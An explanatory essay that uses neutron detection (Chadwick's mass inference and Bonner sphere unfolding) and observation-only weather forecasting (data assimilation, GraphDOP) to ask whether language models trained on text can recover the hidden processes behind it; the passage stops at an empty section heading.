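# Can a model learn a hidden process from indirect observations? Neutrons, weather, and language models trained on text

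## What it means to learn a hidden process from indirect observations

Much of science concerns things that nobody can observe directly. Neutrons carry no electric charge, so physicists detect them by recording the charged particles they set in motion. Weather satellites measure the radiation that reaches orbit, and forecasters use it to infer conditions in the air and on the ground below. In both cases, the learner observes only a correlate, a quantity that varies with the hidden one. Mathematicians call the task of inferring the hidden quantity from its correlate an inverse problem.

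Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a new case of this old problem. Developers first train them on enormous quantities of text. Text records what people chose to write about the world, so a model learns about tides or illness from it only indirectly. People disagree about how much of the world a model can recover this way. Part of the dispute is specific to language, including an argument that text alone cannot supply meaning. Much of it is the general question of when indirect observations determine the process that produced them and when they support only good predictions.

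### From hidden state to model

A hidden state is everything about a system at one moment that affects what happens next. The hidden process turns each state into the next. An observation operator turns states into records, which make up the data a model learns from. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes much the same steps for neural networks, the layered programs of adjustable numbers on which modern AI runs. In its example of a network that classifies handwritten digits, the world contains people with pens, and the observation operator includes cameras and digitisation. Nobody could write down that world or that operator exactly, and the paper's definitions do not require it.

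| | Hidden state | Observation operator | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite reading | Temperature and moisture of the air and surface | Emission and absorption of radiation on its way to the instrument | Intensity of radiation in each wavelength band |
| Neutron count | Neutrons passing through a detector | Collisions and nuclear reactions that free charged particles, then the electronics | Electrical pulses |
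| Text | The situation a writer describes, and the writer's own beliefs and aims | Noticing, judging what is worth saying, choosing words | A sequence of words |

Physicists can write down the operators for satellites and neutron detectors and check them in a laboratory. The operator for text includes the writer, and writers leave out what they think is obvious, copy one another, make mistakes and invent things, each in a different way.

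### Three levels of success

A learner may only predict the observations, giving high probability to the records that come next. It may also achieve state recovery, which means a researcher can read the current hidden state from the learner's internal activity. Process recovery requires the learner's rule for how the state changes to stay correct in conditions that its training data did not cover. From here on, we say a model has a world model if it makes its predictions using an internal representation of the states and rules behind the data.

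A program can predict a process perfectly without representing its state. Li and colleagues describe one that predicts the next board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. It never errs, but it would be odd to say that it contains a model of the game. The table is feasible because tic-tac-toe has only about a quarter of a million possible games. No computer could hold such a table for chess, so a program that predicts chess positions well must use something more compact. Much of the optimism about language models rests on this fact. But the more compact method need not be the true process. It could be a large collection of rules of thumb that happen to work on the games people play.

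It is just as easy to construct a case in which a learner recovers the state but not the process. Suppose a learner has the height and speed of a stone at every instant as it falls from a table, so none of the state is hidden. A rule in which speed grows steadily fits these records, and so does a rule that includes air resistance, because over a metre the two differ by less than the measurement error. The learner could therefore have the wrong rule. The two rules give different predictions for a stone dropped from an aeroplane. Under the first, it keeps accelerating until it hits the ground, and under the second, it settles at a constant speed.

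A model that predicts a single step well can also make much larger errors when it runs forward on its own output. Wang, Cai and Hong (2026), in *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model*, simulated a number that keeps nine tenths of its value at each step and then gains random noise. The rule they fitted recovered the coefficient 0.9 almost exactly, and its mean squared error one step ahead was 0.998, about as low as the noise allows. Sixteen steps ahead, with no new observations, the error was 5.10. The true coefficient gives the same error, because noise accumulates over the sixteen steps, and the one-step score doesn't measure that accumulation.

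The second construction raises a more serious problem. Each value is the square of the previous one, plus noise with mean zero and variance one. Starting from zero, the best single guess for the next value is zero, and feeding that guess back in gives zero again. But the true average after two steps is one, because squaring turns negative noise positive. A learner can therefore predict the average exactly one step ahead and still get it wrong two steps ahead.

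This applies less to language models than the title of the paper might suggest. The learners in these examples produce one best guess, whereas a language model gives a probability for every possible next token. If those probabilities were exactly right after every possible opening, multiplying them together would give the right probability for a text of any length. In practice, no model is exactly right, and its own output can lead it to openings unlike those in its training data, so predicting one step well does not guarantee predicting many steps well. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) also shows that the internal activity of even a perfect text predictor can drift in directions that its output layer ignores. This drift is harmless when the model writes words and reads them back, but it matters in designs that feed the internal activity straight back in. In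 those designs, a good prediction score does not guarantee that the internal dynamics are right.

### What the evidence can determine

More training or a larger network can fix some of these failures. Others come from limits in the evidence, and no learner can fix them. A feature of the hidden process is identifiable if processes that differ in that feature always produce different observations.

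A satellite's microwave instrument might read 270 K for a patch of ground. Ignoring the atmosphere, this reading is the ground's temperature multiplied by its emissivity, a number between zero and one that measures how efficiently a surface radiates. Ground at 300 K (27 °C) with an emissivity of 0.90 gives 270 K. Ground at 284 K (11 °C) with an emissivity of 0.95 gives 269.8 K, which is the same reading for practical purposes. Repeating the measurement would determine the product more precisely, but it still wouldn't determine the temperature or the emissivity.

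An infrared reading, which is a different kind of evidence, resolves the ambiguity. Most natural surfaces radiate almost perfectly in the infrared, so the reading gives the temperature nearly directly. If it gives 284 K, the microwave emissivity must be 0.95. The microwave data alone had already identified the product of temperature and emissivity, so observations can identify some features of a process while leaving others undetermined.

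Sometimes a second reading from the same instrument can resolve an ambiguity in the first. Wang and colleagues consider an observer who receives only the horizontal position of a point moving round a circle. On a circle of radius one, a reading of 0.5 fits one point in the upper half and another in the lower half. If the point turns anticlockwise by 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) per step, the next reading will be about 0.12 in the first case and 0.80 in the second, which distinguishes the two. In their experiment, which added noise to both the motion and the readings, a network that received only the current reading had a mean squared error of 0.778 sixteen steps ahead. With a window of eight readings, the error fell to 0.056.

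Li and colleagues cite a general result proved by the mathematician Floris Takens. If a smooth, deterministic system has a state of *n* dimensions, then under mild conditions 2*n* + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are enough to reconstruct a faithful, if distorted, copy of the hidden dynamics. Indirect observation alone therefore doesn't prevent us from recovering a hidden process, even when each observation discards nearly all the information about its state. However, the theorem assumes one fixed observation rule and no noise, and writing satisfies neither condition.

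A feature can also be identifiable but take too much computation to recover in practice. The product of two large prime numbers determines the primes, but finding them takes far more work than multiplying them. What a model could learn from text therefore depends both on whether the text determines the answer and on whether the model can do the computation.

### The optimistic claim about text

Language models learn by next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of one. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow, and training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the one that did. Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, write the quantity to maximise as the average, over the training texts, of

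Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position *t*. Only tokens appear in it. Nothing in the formula rewards a model directly for having the right hidden state, or penalises it for having the wrong one.

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023 that to predict the next token well, a model has to understand "the underlying reality" that produced it. He reasoned that to compress the statistics of text into a limited network, a model has to learn what it is about the world that creates those statistics, including people's thoughts and feelings. Sutskever has also described text as a shadow that causal processes cast. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, used the same image that year. In a passage that the forum commenter Connor Blake quotes, he wrote that the language model GPT-4 has to model "the thoughts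 in your mind whose shadow is your text output".

The claim is convincing for some kinds of text. A model of the moon and the harbour is more useful for predicting the next line of a tide table than any knowledge of how people phrase things. The same goes for instrument logs and the results sections of scientific papers.

A shorter version of the argument treats modelling as transitive. People write that Paris is the capital of France far more often than they write that Lyon is, because Paris is the capital. On this view, text therefore models the world, and because a language model models text, it models the world too.

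Tide tables change when the tides do, and newspapers would be useless if their sentences did not vary with events. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) nevertheless denies that text models the world at all. It draws on the linguist Witold Mańczak, for whom language is a self-contained universe of texts and not a map of physical reality. On that view, a language model is a successful model of language, and the complaint that it lacks a world model misses the point. Examples like tide tables and newspapers make this hard to accept as a general account.

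The two premises support the conclusion less strongly than they seem to. Correlation, a simple measure of how closely one thing tracks another, is not always transitive, though *When is correlation transitive?* explains that it sometimes is. Suppose that writing on some subject is the sum of two independent and equally variable parts, the facts and the fashion. The writing then has a correlation of about 0.71 with the facts. A model that learned only the fashion would also have a correlation of about 0.71 with the writing, but zero correlation with the facts.

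Strong links repair this. If *a* is the correlation between world and text, and *b* that between text and model, then the correlation between world and model must be at least

*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

When both correlations are 0.9, the minimum is 0.62. As *b* approaches one, the model's correlation with the world approaches the text's, so better prediction reduces this particular problem.

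It does not address the problem of identifiability. Some who find the transitivity argument persuasive accept that all human writing may fit many possible worlds, including ours. A perfect predictor would then have learned something those worlds share, and whatever led it to favor one of them would come from outside the text, such as a built-in preference for simple explanations. Alaswad and colleagues formalize this point by treating text as a lossy observation of a hidden state. They argue that because different states can produce the same words, more text may never reveal which state produced them.

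How much this matters depends on the subject. In one part of their study, they wrote the rules of a new game, FLUX, in ordinary language and compiled them into an exact simulator, so the text specified the process completely. Programs trained in the simulator won about 79% of their games, while language models playing from text won 11%. Missing information about the rules cannot explain the language models' lower win rate. The comparison also doesn't isolate the value of having the state, because the winning programs had practised the game as well.

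Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, put a number on what words leave open. They write M for what a speaker means, U for the utterance and C for the context, and measure uncertainty in bits:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

On the left is the uncertainty about the meaning for someone who has the words alone. On the right it splits into the ambiguity that remains even for a listener on the spot, and the part that the context would clear up. When a builder shouts "Slab!", to borrow their example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, his workmates know that he wants one brought to him. The word by itself might equally be a warning. From this they derive a ceiling on *p*, the probability that any reader of the utterance recovers the meaning, when there are *N* possible meanings:

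*p* ≤ 1 − (H(M | U) − H₂(*p*)) / log(*N* − 1).

Here H₂(*p*) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability *p*. If an utterance leaves four meanings equally likely, the uncertainty is two bits and the ceiling is one in four, regardless of how much training data there is.

The theorem is sound but narrower than it may appear. It concerns an utterance without its context, whereas a model that reads a whole document receives much of the context as further text. It also limits only the recovery of a state, in this case what one speaker meant on one occasion. Evidence about a process accumulates across texts, so a reader who cannot tell what this builder wanted can still learn how building sites work from thousands of other accounts, provided that those accounts do not all leave out the same facts.

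Blake questions that proviso. Replying to Yudkowsky's argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, he compared text to a CT scan, which can find a tumour but cannot show which gene mutated. He argued that text is a low-dimensional projection of a very complex structure, and that recovering the structure from the text may be impossible. Researchers at Meta and New York University have a similar worry. The Decoder reports that they call text a lossy compression of reality and compare a language model to a prisoner in Plato's cave, who can describe the shadows well but has never seen what casts them.

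The CT scan is a better example than Blake may have intended, because it shows both what indirect observations can recover and what they can't. A single X-ray image cannot show how deep a tumour lies, but a computer can reconstruct the body in three dimensions from many images taken at different angles. Blake attributes the gene's absence from the scan to resolution, but a somewhat sharper scanner would not help, since a small change in DNA leaves the way tissue absorbs X-rays practically unaltered. Finding the gene takes another instrument, as finding the ground temperature did. Text can likewise reveal a thing that many writers have described from different positions, but not a fact that made no difference to what anyone wrote. Text often contains the other instrument's readings too, since laboratories write up their gene sequencing.

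### Probes and interventions

Arguments of this kind set limits on what a model could have learned. To find out what a particular network did learn, researchers look inside it. A probe is a simple predictor, usually linear, trained to read a chosen quantity from the network's internal activity. An intervention is a deliberate change to the world or to that internal activity, made to see what follows.

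Li and colleagues illustrate both with a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Radford's team had not trained it to judge whether a review was favourable, but they found a single neuron, one number in the network's internal activity, that tracked the reviewer's sentiment as well as the best purpose-built systems of the time. The network wrote negative reviews when they fixed the neuron's value at zero and positive ones when they fixed it at one. The neuron's match with sentiment shows that the network contained information about the writer's attitude, and the change in the reviews shows that it used that information.

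A successful probe does not by itself show that the network learned the quantity, because the quantity may be just as easy to read from the raw data. Counts of which words occur near each other contain rough maps of geography and social relations, and by Takens's theorem a series of readings can be enough to reconstruct a whole dynamical system. Li and colleagues therefore ask whether an equally simple probe works on the input, and they suggest comparing the trained network with a random function. They also ask whether the task required the quantity, since a network trained to label sentiment will naturally represent sentiment. Even when a quantity passes these checks, the network may not use it, so the intervention is still needed.

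All of this concerns recovering the current state. Li and colleagues say they leave aside how a network might represent the effects of actions, and reading the current state from a network cannot show whether it has learned the right rule for how that state changes. Two processes that agree everywhere in the data can differ only outside it, so researchers have to test the rule under new conditions, such as dropping the stone from higher up or giving a weather model a storm stronger than any in its training data.

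## Inferring neutrons from the particles they set in motion

Physicists discovered the neutron and measured its mass without recording one directly. Their reasoning shows what they needed besides records of the particles that neutrons set in motion.

A charged particle crossing a gas pulls electrons off the atoms near its path, leaving a trail of electrons and ions that a detector can collect as an electrical pulse. A neutron has no charge, so it hardly affects electrons. It travels in a straight line until it hits a nucleus, which seldom happens because nuclei are so small. *The Existence of a Neutron* (James Chadwick, 1932) gives Philip Dee's estimate that a neutron makes at most one pair of ions in three metres of air. A proton with the energy of Chadwick's fastest neutrons, 5.7 million electron volts (MeV), stops after about 40 centimetres of air. At 35 electron volts per pair, the figure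 Chadwick used, it makes about 160,000 pairs over that distance.

### How detectors register a neutral particle

Neutron detectors contain nuclei that release charged particles, or recoil as charged particles themselves, when a neutron hits them. One common choice is helium-3, a light form of helium:

n + ³He → p + ³H + 764 keV.

The helium-3 nucleus absorbs the neutron and splits into a proton and a triton, the nucleus of the heaviest form of hydrogen. If the neutron is slow, the two particles share 764 thousand electron volts (keV) of kinetic energy, and the proton, which is lighter, takes three quarters of it. *Development of a Bonner Sphere Neutron Spectrometer from a Commercial Neutron Dosimeter* (Chu, Fung and colleagues, 2016) describes an instrument built around a helium-3 detector, and the spectrometer in *Neutron background measurements at China Jinping underground laboratory* (2016)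 has eight helium-3 counters.

Boron-10 similarly captures a neutron and breaks into a lithium-7 nucleus and an alpha particle, which is a helium-4 nucleus. Doctors use the same reaction to treat cancer. The two fragments travel less than ten micrometres, about the width of a cell, so most of the damage stays inside tumour cells that have taken up boron (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *A physically constrained Energy Spectrum Superposition Method-Machine Learning coupling algorithm*).

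Fast neutrons can also be detected without capture, when they knock protons out of a hydrogen-rich material. A proton has almost the same mass as a neutron, so it can receive anywhere from none to all of the neutron's energy, depending on how directly the neutron hits it.

These reactions preserve different information about the neutron. A neutron of 0.025 electron volts and one of 1 electron volt both produce a pulse of 764 keV in helium-3, because their energy is negligible compared with what the reaction releases. The pulse therefore shows that a slow neutron arrived but reveals almost nothing about its speed. A single recoiling proton sets a lower limit on the neutron's speed, but only a lower limit, because a fast neutron can produce a slow proton in a glancing collision. Chadwick avoided this problem by using only the fastest recoils, which come from head-on collisions.

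### Chadwick's two gases

By 1930 Walther Bothe and Herbert Becker had found that beryllium emits a very penetrating radiation when alpha particles from polonium strike it. Physicists took this for gamma rays, which are high-energy photons. Irène Curie and Frédéric Joliot then found that the radiation knocked protons out of paraffin wax. They supposed photons were bouncing off the protons and calculated that each photon would need an energy of about 50 MeV.

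Chadwick saw two problems with this before doing any new experiments. An alpha particle merging with a beryllium nucleus could release at most about 14 MeV. The accepted formula for photon scattering also gave a rate thousands of times lower than the observed one. Neither objection was quite conclusive, because the first relied on assumptions about how nuclei are built and the second applied to protons a formula physicists had checked on electrons.

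He then measured the recoils himself. He placed sheets of aluminium between the wax and his detector until no protons got through, and from their range he obtained a top speed of 3.3 × 10⁹ cm/s, about a tenth of the speed of light. The most energy that a photon of energy *E* can give to a nucleus of mass *m* is

2*E*² / (2*E* + *mc*²),

where *c* is the speed of light. To give a proton 5.7 MeV, the photon needs 55 MeV. The same photon can give a nitrogen nucleus, which is fourteen times heavier, at most 0.45 MeV, enough for about 13,000 pairs of ions. Some of the nitrogen recoils in Chadwick's detector made 30,000 to 40,000. His February letter to *Nature*, *Possible Existence of a Neutron* (1932), had already reported the mismatch with slightly different figures: a photon of 52 MeV, about 10,000 ions expected and at least 30,000 seen.

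Tracks in an expansion chamber, where droplets condense along a charged particle's path, suggested that nitrogen reached at least 4 × 10⁸ cm/s. A photon would need about 90 MeV to produce that speed. If the beam had contained 90 MeV photons, they would have knocked protons out of the wax with about 14 MeV, but the fastest protons had 5.7 MeV. Norman Feather later measured a speed of 4.7 × 10⁸ cm/s for nitrogen, which makes the discrepancy worse by raising the required photon energy to just over 100 MeV.

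A particle with mass removes the conflict. Suppose it has mass *M*, in units of the proton's mass, and speed *V*, and hits a nucleus of mass *m* at rest. After a head-on collision the particle moves at *V*′ and the nucleus at *u*. Conservation of momentum gives *M*(*V* − *V*′) = *mu*, and conservation of energy gives *M*(*V*² − *V*′²) = *mu*². Dividing the second equation by the first leaves *V* + *V*′ = *u*, and substituting for *V*′ gives

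*u* = 2*MV* / (*M* + *m*).

Hydrogen alone cannot determine the mass. A particle as heavy as a proton moving at 3.3 × 10⁹ cm/s fits the hydrogen result, and so does one ten times heavier moving at 1.8 × 10⁹ cm/s. The first would drive nitrogen to 4.4 × 10⁸ cm/s, however, and the second to 1.5 × 10⁹ cm/s. Dividing the hydrogen equation by the nitrogen one eliminates the unknown speed:

(*M* + 14) / (*M* + 1) = (3.3 × 10⁹) / (4.7 × 10⁸) ≈ 7.02.

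This gives *M* ≈ 1.16, though Chadwick printed 1.15. He thought the nitrogen speed could easily be wrong by 10%, which would put *M* between about 0.9 and 1.4. That range was narrow enough for him to conclude that the particle's mass is close to the proton's.

The hypothesis also held up in a new arrangement. When Chadwick turned the source round, the neutrons reaching the wax had left the beryllium at a little over 90 degrees to the incoming alpha particles. He calculated that they should move slightly slower than 2.77 × 10⁹ cm/s, and measured 2.74 × 10⁹. This came closer to testing the process than another measurement in the original position would have.

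He was less successful at working out what the neutron is made of. He used the energy balance of a similar reaction in boron to estimate its mass at 1.0067 atomic units, slightly below the 1.0078 of a proton and an electron together. He took this as strong support for the idea that a neutron is a proton and an electron bound together. Later measurements showed that the neutron is about 0.8 MeV heavier than the pair, and the shortfall he found was within the maximum errors of the nuclear masses he used. The recoil experiments could not have revealed his mistake. They could be used to determine the neutron's mass but not its internal structure, because uncharged particles of equal mass produce the same top recoil speeds whatever their structure.

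Chadwick said explicitly that his argument assumed the conservation of energy and momentum, which his experiment did not establish. A physicist who rejected that assumption could keep the photon explanation. This was a serious possibility in 1932, when Niels Bohr was prepared to give up energy conservation to explain beta decay, another nuclear process.

### More energies than detectors

The energy spectrum of the neutrons in a place such as a hospital treatment room is the number of neutrons at each energy. Physicists often measure it with Bonner spheres, which are polyethylene balls with a detector for slow neutrons at the centre. Collisions with hydrogen in the plastic slow the neutrons down. Fast neutrons tend to escape from a small sphere before they are slow enough to register, while a large sphere absorbs many of the slow ones before they reach the centre. Small spheres therefore respond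 most to low energies and large spheres to high ones.

In *Development and Experimental Characterization of a Compact 228Th–D2O Photoneutron Source* (2026), physicists measured the same neutron field with nine such arrangements in turn. Each count rate *Cᵢ* is a weighted sum over the energy bands,

*Cᵢ* = Σⱼ *Rᵢⱼ* φⱼ,

where φⱼ is the number of neutrons in band *j* and *Rᵢⱼ* is the response of sphere *i* to that band. Computer simulations that follow neutrons at random through the plastic supply the responses. Only the φⱼ remain to find, but there are usually far more of them than there are spheres. The physicists behind *Measurements of the neutron background for the Colorado Underground Research Institute (CURIE)* (2026) had seven readings for 140 bands. That leaves at least 133 independent ways to alter the spectrum without altering any reading.

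Three bands and two detectors are enough to see the problem. Suppose that the first detector responds equally to bands 1 and 2, the second responds equally to bands 2 and 3, and both read 5:

φ₁ + φ₂ = 5
φ₂ + φ₃ = 5.

Every spectrum of the form (5 − *t*, *t*, 5 − *t*) fits exactly for any *t* from 0 to 5, so the total could be anywhere from 5 to 10 neutrons. As with the satellite's microwave reading, measuring for longer would not narrow the range. The limits on *t* come from knowing that no band can contain fewer than zero neutrons, not from the readings.

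Some quantities don't depend on *t*. φ₁ always equals φ₃, and φ₁ + 2φ₂ + φ₃ is always 10. If a neutron in the middle band did twice as much biological damage as a neutron in either of the other bands, a safety officer could know the dose exactly without knowing the spectrum.

Unfolding means choosing one spectrum from all those that fit the measurements, and most methods start from a guess. The MLEM algorithm computes the readings that the guess would produce, compares them with the real ones and rescales each band accordingly, repeating until the readings agree. In the example, a flat guess of (1, 1, 1) would produce readings of 2 and 2, so MLEM multiplies every band by 2.5 and stops at (2.5, 2.5, 2.5). A guess of (1, 3, 1) would produce 4 and 4, and it ends as (1.25, 3.75, 1.25). Both answers match the measurements perfectly, and each keeps the shape of its starting guess because the measurements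 changed only the overall scale.

With real instruments, the readings constrain the spectrum more than this, though fine detail still depends on the starting guess. In *Neutron spectrometry of (p,n) based neutron fields at the University of Helsinki* (2026), physicists unfolded the same measurements from three starting spectra: two from detailed simulations of the source and a flat one with no information about energy. For neutrons made with 1,960 keV protons, the result from the flat start followed the others quite well but lacked their fine structure, which had come from the simulations. According to *Ambient Neutron Measurement at Taishan Antineutrino Observatory* (2022), a starting spectrum too far from the true one has a large chance of producing a wrong result.

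A test on a known source helps, but less than one might expect. Before working underground, the CURIE team measured a plutonium–beryllium source and recovered the expected spectrum. They had used that spectrum as the starting guess for MLEM and a similar algorithm, which explains part of the agreement in shape. The test is better evidence that the response matrix agrees with the count rates than that the method could recover an unfamiliar spectrum.

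### Neural networks and their training spectra

A neural network can do the unfolding without an explicit guess. *Interpretable Neutron Spectrum Reconstruction Based on Two-Stage ANFIS Learning with SHAP Regularization*, a 2026 conference abstract by Chizhov, Lebedev and colleagues, describes a network of readable if-then rules trained to turn ten sphere readings into a spectrum of 60 bands. On test data its weighted R², the share of the variation in the spectra that its predictions account for, was about 0.86. This fell to about 0.84 after a second round of training, which used a penalty to control how much the network relied on each sphere. We can't tell from the score alone how much of the remaining variation, roughly 15%, a better network could recover and how much the ten readings leave undetermined.

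The network's training set also acts as a prior. *Data Augmentation for Neutron Spectrum Unfolding with Neural Networks* (2022) advises leaving out physically unrealistic spectra because the readings do not determine the spectrum. In an earlier project, reported in *Neutron spectrum unfolding using deep learning models for tabular data*, Chizhov (2025) generated 500,000 artificial spectra for training by mixing standard shapes for slow, intermediate, fast and very fast neutrons. When several spectra fit the readings, a network trained this way will favour spectra like those in its training set.

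The result is also hard to check. Chizhov tested on 375 spectra from the literature, 251 of them from an International Atomic Energy Agency collection, and notes that some of these may contain unphysical waves left over from earlier unfolding. In such cases, the spectrum treated as correct was itself inferred from sphere counts. Gómez-Ros, Bedogni and colleagues (2022) dealt with this in *Results of the EURADOS international comparison exercise on neutron spectra unfolding* by simulating four realistic situations, including a medical accelerator and a workplace, and deriving reference spectra for each.

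Unfolding networks also have an advantage over language models. Their training data pairs the readings with the hidden spectrum, whereas next-token prediction uses only the text.

### Observation, data and phenomena

Philosophers have disagreed about whether work like this counts as observation. Dudley Shapere's *The Concept of Observation in Science and Philosophy* (1982) examines astrophysicists' claim that they directly observe the core of the Sun. Light from the core scatters so often that it takes many thousands of years to escape and loses nearly all trace of where it began. Neutrinos, neutral particles that barely interact with matter, escape almost unhindered and reach the Earth in about eight minutes. Raymond Davis detected a few of them in a tank of cleaning fluid deep in a mine by counting the radioactive argon atoms they produced from chlorine.

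On Shapere's account, scientists observe something directly when information travels from it to a suitable receptor without interference. The receptor need not be a human sense organ. What counts as observation therefore depends on what scientists know about the source, the journey and the detector, and that knowledge can be wrong. Davis found only about a third of the neutrinos that theory predicted. The prediction had not accounted for neutrinos changing type on the way from the Sun, and the chlorine in Davis's detector responded to only one type. Many had suspected an error in the model of the Sun or in the experiment. Physicists in Canada confirmed the change of type in 2001 and 2002 with a detector that could register the other types.

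James Bogen and James Woodward's *Saving the Phenomena* (1988) gives background theory a smaller role. It distinguishes data, the records a particular experiment leaves, from phenomena, the stable features of the world that theories explain. Lead melts at about 327 °C, but thermometer readings taken as it melts scatter around that value, and no theory of lead explains each one. Scientists can infer the phenomenon from the data without a detailed account of how every reading arose if they have reason to trust the procedure, for example because they have controlled for likely errors. In Chadwick's case, the data were deflections on photographic paper, and the top speeds of the recoils were phenomena.

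If Shapere is right that observation needs a theory of the whole route from source to receptor, a model trained only on records is at a large disadvantage because it starts without one. Bogen and Woodward's view is more favorable to the model, because a procedure can be reliable without such a theory, though someone still has to establish that it is.

### What a passive learner may lack

Chadwick had a theory of collisions, knew how his detectors responded, and could change the target. A model trained passively on records that other people chose to make may have none of these advantages.

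Without the collision law, Chadwick could have learned very little from the two top speeds, because any number of rules could fit them. More data can partly make up for missing theory. A learner with precise recoil speeds for a dozen elements of known mass could notice that they all fall on the curve 2*MV*/(*M* + *m*), and so find the law and the neutron's mass together. That requires much more evidence than Chadwick needed, and it assumes the learner already has the speeds.

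He didn't have them directly either. Feather measured a track 3.5 millimetres long, which could be converted to a speed only because Patrick Blackett and D. S. Lees had already measured how far nitrogen atoms of various speeds travel. A learner without that calibration must work out how track length relates to speed, much as some weather models must learn how an instrument's readings relate to the air.

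Freedom to experiment is harder to replace. A passive learner can benefit from nitrogen data as much as Chadwick did, provided that someone collected them. But when Chadwick compared gases, he knew that only the gas had changed, because he had left the source in place. If the records for each gas came from a different laboratory with a different source, a passive learner could mistake a difference between sources for a difference between gases, and it could not run an experiment to tell them apart.

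The contrast is less stark for a model trained on text, because scientists write down how they did their experiments. Chadwick's paper contains the collision equations, the calibrations, and what he changed and held fixed. A reader can sometimes reach the right conclusion before the experimenters do. According to colleagues in Rome, the physicist Ettore Majorana read Curie and Joliot's report of protons leaving paraffin and saw at once that they had found a neutral proton without recognising it. He had no beryllium source, but he knew the theory and could read what others had measured. Still, anyone willing to doubt the theoretical objections could explain the published hydrogen result with a photon, until measurements on other elements made that explanation untenable.

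## Forecasting weather from instrument readings alone

Weather forecasters, like neutron physicists, usually have theory to help them. They have equations for how air moves and formulas for how it emits radiation. Researchers at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) have been testing how much a neural network can learn without either. Their network, GraphDOP, predicts future readings from past readings by satellites, weather stations and balloons, much as a language model predicts text from earlier text. Here, though, the researchers can compare the result with a well-measured atmosphere.

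### What a satellite sounder measures

A sounder is a satellite instrument that measures the radiation rising from the Earth in several narrow bands, or channels. Meteorologists express each measurement as a brightness temperature, which is the temperature at which a perfect radiator would emit the same intensity. Air at every height emits some radiation and absorbs some of what comes from below, so a single reading blends the temperatures of a deep layer of air. In the microwave range, the brightness temperature *Bᵢ* of channel *i* is roughly a weighted sum,

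*Bᵢ* = Σₖ *wᵢₖ* *Tₖ*,

where *Tₖ* is the temperature at level *k* and *wᵢₖ* is the share of the signal that comes from that level.

The equation for Bonner spheres has the same form and leads to the same ambiguity. If a channel is equally sensitive to two layers, a reading of 240 K could come from layers at 250 K and 230 K or from layers at 245 K and 235 K. Other channels help because each is most sensitive to a different height. But ATMS, a microwave sounder on American satellites, has 22 channels, while ECMWF describes the atmosphere at 137 levels. Humidity, cloud and the ground's emissivity are further unknowns that affect the readings.

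### Data assimilation and reanalysis

Forecasters deal with this ambiguity through data assimilation, which combines new readings with a recent forecast. In its simplest form, the calculation is

*xₐ* = *x_b* + *K*(*y* − *Hx_b*).

Here *x_b* is the state the earlier forecast predicted for this moment, *y* is the set of readings and *H* is the observation operator. The term in brackets is the difference between the actual readings and those the forecast implies. *K* converts that difference into a correction that accounts for the usual size of errors in the forecast and the instruments. Meteorologists call the corrected state *xₐ* an analysis.

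Suppose the forecast puts the two layers at 250 K and 230 K, and the satellite, which measures their average, reads 241 K instead of the expected 240 K. The reading cannot show which layer's forecast is too cold. If forecasts are typically wrong by 2 K in the first layer and 1 K in the second, the errors are unrelated, and the instrument is almost perfect, then *K* raises the first layer's estimate by 1.6 K and the second's by 0.4 K. The average now matches the reading, but the split between the layers comes entirely from prior knowledge of the forecast's errors.

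For each 12-hour period, ECMWF's method, 4D-Var, searches for the starting state whose forecast best fits the more than 20 million observations it uses. Because a physics-based model connects one hour to the next, 4D-Var can infer conditions that the instruments don't measure directly. For example, if a patch of moist air appears further east in each reading, the best-fitting state must include a wind that carries it east.

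A reanalysis applies one such system to decades of old observations to produce a complete gridded history of the weather. Most AI weather models have trained on ECMWF's reanalysis, ERA5. These models contain no equations of motion, but their training data reflects those equations because a physics-based model filled the gaps between observations. *Learning from Nature* (Lean, Alexe and colleagues, 2025) points out that the networks learn the physical relationships embedded in that data. They also learn its errors, which are largest for quantities such as rainfall and surface temperature, according to *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026). The success of these models is therefore little evidence of what a network could learn from readings alone.

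### How GraphDOP works

Mihai Alexe and colleagues introduced a network in *GraphDOP* (2024) that receives 12 hours of instrument readings and predicts the readings of the next 12 hours.

Each type of instrument has its own encoder, which converts a reading into a list of numbers and passes it to the nearest point on a global grid. The grid has 40,320 points, about 111 km apart, and each holds 1,024 numbers that combine information from all the nearby instruments. The researchers do not assign any of these numbers a meaning, such as temperature or pressure. Together, the numbers form the latent state, the network's internal counterpart to the state of the atmosphere.

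Next, a processor moves the latent state forward in time. It is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, and it passes information between neighbouring grid points. In the version Lean and colleagues studied, each step covers three hours, and four steps complete the window.

Decoders turn the latent state back into readings. To predict a reading, a decoder uses the three nearest grid points, the place and time of the measurement and, for a satellite, the viewing angle. Researchers can therefore request a predicted reading for any instrument at any place, even where that instrument has never made a measurement. For forecasts beyond 12 hours, the network uses its own predicted readings as its next input.

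Each part has a counterpart in standard forecasting. Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Direct Observation Prediction*, describe the encoders as a learned form of data assimilation, the processor as a learned forecast model and the decoders as learned observation operators. Training adjusts all three together to minimise

*L* = (1/*N*) Σ *w* (*y* − *ŷ*)²,

where *y* is a real reading, *ŷ* is the predicted one, *w* is a fixed weight for that instrument and channel, and *N* is the number of readings. As with next-token prediction, only the records appear in the formula.

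Lean and colleagues write that the network uses no prior knowledge, which is slightly too strong. Alexe and colleagues used ERA5 to remove gross errors from some of the station and balloon data. Lean and colleagues included winds that meteorologists estimate by tracking clouds between satellite images. Alexe and colleagues left these out because estimating the clouds' height typically requires a physics-based model. These uses of prior knowledge help the network far less than training on ERA5 itself would.

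### Separating the weather from the instrument

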